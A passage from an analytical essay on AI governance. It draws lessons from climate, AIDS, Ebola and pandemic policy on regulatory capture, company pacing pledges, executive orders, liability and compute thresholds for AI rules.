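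Climate campaigners made a different mistake with numbers, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*. Many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. The essay compares this with the long argument over when AI will match general human abilities. A forecast date attracts attention, but it can pass without a noticeable disaster even if the danger is growing.

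Relying on checkable claims has a drawback, because nobody can test the worst dangers in advance. A government that waited for proof that people could permanently lose control of AI would act too late. Weak claims also do not always hurt a cause. AIDS funding kept rising after critics had refuted several such claims, but by then cheap drugs were saving patients, and anyone could count them. Limits on AI may never have such visible benefits, because nobody can identify the people saved when a catastrophe is prevented. Advocates of limits therefore depend more on their credibility than AIDS campaigners did.

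### Who decides and who benefits

Indonesia withheld influenza virus samples because it did not expect to be able to buy the vaccine made from them. The lesson for AI is to settle who makes the rules and who gains from them before an emergency, while all sides still have something to bargain with.

In the pacing dispute, the people asking for rules would themselves be subject to them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse. But he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wanted regulation but did not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

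From the opposite political side, Sacks criticized a draft safety bill in October that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and he expected this to include many start-ups as computing became cheaper. Large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect them from competition. Yet Sacks said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to the most advanced companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). His objection was therefore partly about which companies the bill would cover, and Congress could change that without abandoning the rules.

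The charge of regulatory capture is worth checking, but it does not show that the danger is false. Holbrooke brought AIDS to the Security Council partly for his own political reasons, but the disease was still killing millions of people. Support from several rival companies does not refute the charge, because all of them could benefit from keeping newcomers out. A better test is how much the law would burden its supporters. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow the leading companies most, since a start-up has no frontier model to hold back.

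Governments outside the United States and China have even less influence. Amodei's plan gives a role to democratic governments and then to authoritarian ones, but only a few states have companies that build the most capable models. The others can take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all members. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that the loudest applause at a recent meeting was for a call to act on AI's effects on children, not for one about biological weapons. This suggests that not everyone shares the priorities of Washington and San Francisco, though delegates may have found children an easier subject to applaud.

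These countries may also get protection late. AI that finds weaknesses in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 gives the American government access to the most advanced models 30 days before public release, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. It could use that month to strengthen American systems, while governments elsewhere might have to wait until attackers had the model too.

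Waiting for access to an AI model that finds software weaknesses resembles the vaccine queue of 2021, but the comparison is an inference and only partly holds. Unlike a dose of vaccine, the same model can serve two cities at once if both have enough computing power and the company's permission. AI companies could promise some computing power and access in advance, much as vaccine makers reserve part of their production under the influenza framework. But a model that finds weaknesses can also be used to attack others, which a vaccine can't. A company would therefore have a safety reason to refuse some buyers, along with the less respectable reasons that rich countries had for keeping vaccine. Sharing repairs for widely used software would carry less risk than sharing the model that found the weaknesses.

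In 1992 Al Gore dismissed faith in adaptation, meaning preparation for the effects of warming, as "a kind of laziness". He later changed his mind, but adaptation stayed underfunded in many of the places that needed it most. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes a similar reluctance about adaptation among people who work on AI safety. It cites researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that preventing dangerous uses gets harder as more developers become able to build advanced models. Preparing hospitals and power grids for attacks would help whether or not the attempt to slow AI succeeds.

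### Who does the work

Soldiers helped fight Ebola when they built clinics and laboratories, but did harm when they sealed off a district. The lesson for AI is to give each task to the institution best suited to it, even if the army has the largest budget.

Deudney's four reasons for keeping environmental damage out of national security apply to AI unevenly:

- His distinction between violence and other harm fails for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI can be a weapon or help people make one. It still works for lost jobs and the gradual loss of human influence.
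- Harm from AI crosses borders, as pollution does, but the companies that build the most capable models have headquarters, staff and data centres that a government can regulate. Two governments, in Washington and Beijing, could cover most of them.
- Some people misuse AI on purpose, unlike most of those who damage the environment, and governments can try to deter them. But threatening to punish a rival state would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.
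- Few companies make frontier AI, so a small, specialized agency could inspect them. Adapting schools, courts and workplaces to AI needs many more people, as environmental repair does.

The case for involving security agencies is much stronger for AI than it was for soil or forests. These agencies know how foreign spies steal secrets, and they have classified information that a civilian inspector might need. A company probably could not by itself protect a valuable model from a determined foreign state.

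Armed forces also want to use AI, so they would have a conflict of interest if they decided which uses were safe. They had no comparable stake in the spread of Ebola or in global warming. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter urging their own companies to resist similar pressure (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). A civilian regulator could instead approve models and investigate accidents, while intelligence agencies helped protect companies from theft. Operation Warp Speed divided responsibilities similarly, with officers handling supplies and civilian regulators deciding whether a vaccine was safe.

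### What would outlast one government

The Pentagon spent about fifteen years planning for climate change, and a new administration undid most of that work within weeks. The health regulations that governments adopted after SARS are still in force more than two decades later, even though the United States has turned against them. This is a reason to govern AI through laws and permanent institutions rather than presidential orders and company promises.

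American AI policy has already changed with the president. Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Trump's own order of June 2026 could disappear as quickly, and its review period shrank from 90 days to 30 before he signed it. The September accord depends on the goodwill of the companies and one administration, and Basu found that it refers only vaguely to future laws.

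Promises by a single company tend to be weaker still, because rivals could overtake a company that waits alone. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who wants AI development to stop, compared the plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. His criticism supports Amodei's claim that only a law can make every company comply.

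Sacks prefers to let courts punish companies whose products cause harm. The European Union is moving in that direction, with strict product liability rules that start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability law lasts and doesn't need a new agency. It works well for a faulty medical program, but poorly for a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage.

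The next chance for an American law comes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, as Parekh noted in a second article. A law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, as well as supporters who stay interested after the July incidents leave the news. *Notes from the other existential risk* borrows the writer Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old system. Climate policy had plenty of disasters and proposals, but for a long time it had no large movement. AI safety is in a similar position. In a survey by Anthropic, 64 percent of people were worried about losing jobs to AI, but only 27 percent were worried about AI escaping control. A law that dealt with both might keep more supporters, just as American base clean-up survived because nearby towns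 wanted it. However, a broader bill would also be harder to pass.

A permanent law can become outdated when the technology changes every few months. Sacks asked whether 10²⁵ calculations still described the most advanced models, and the answer will keep changing as computers improve. In a few years, a fixed threshold could burden ordinary companies yet fail to cover a dangerous model trained more efficiently. The 2005 health regulations avoided a similar problem by replacing a fixed list of diseases with a few questions about each outbreak. An AI law could likewise set out how to decide which models need checks, and let a regulator update the threshold every year. But the government in power could then weaken the law by appointing a regulator who raised the threshold until no model reached it.
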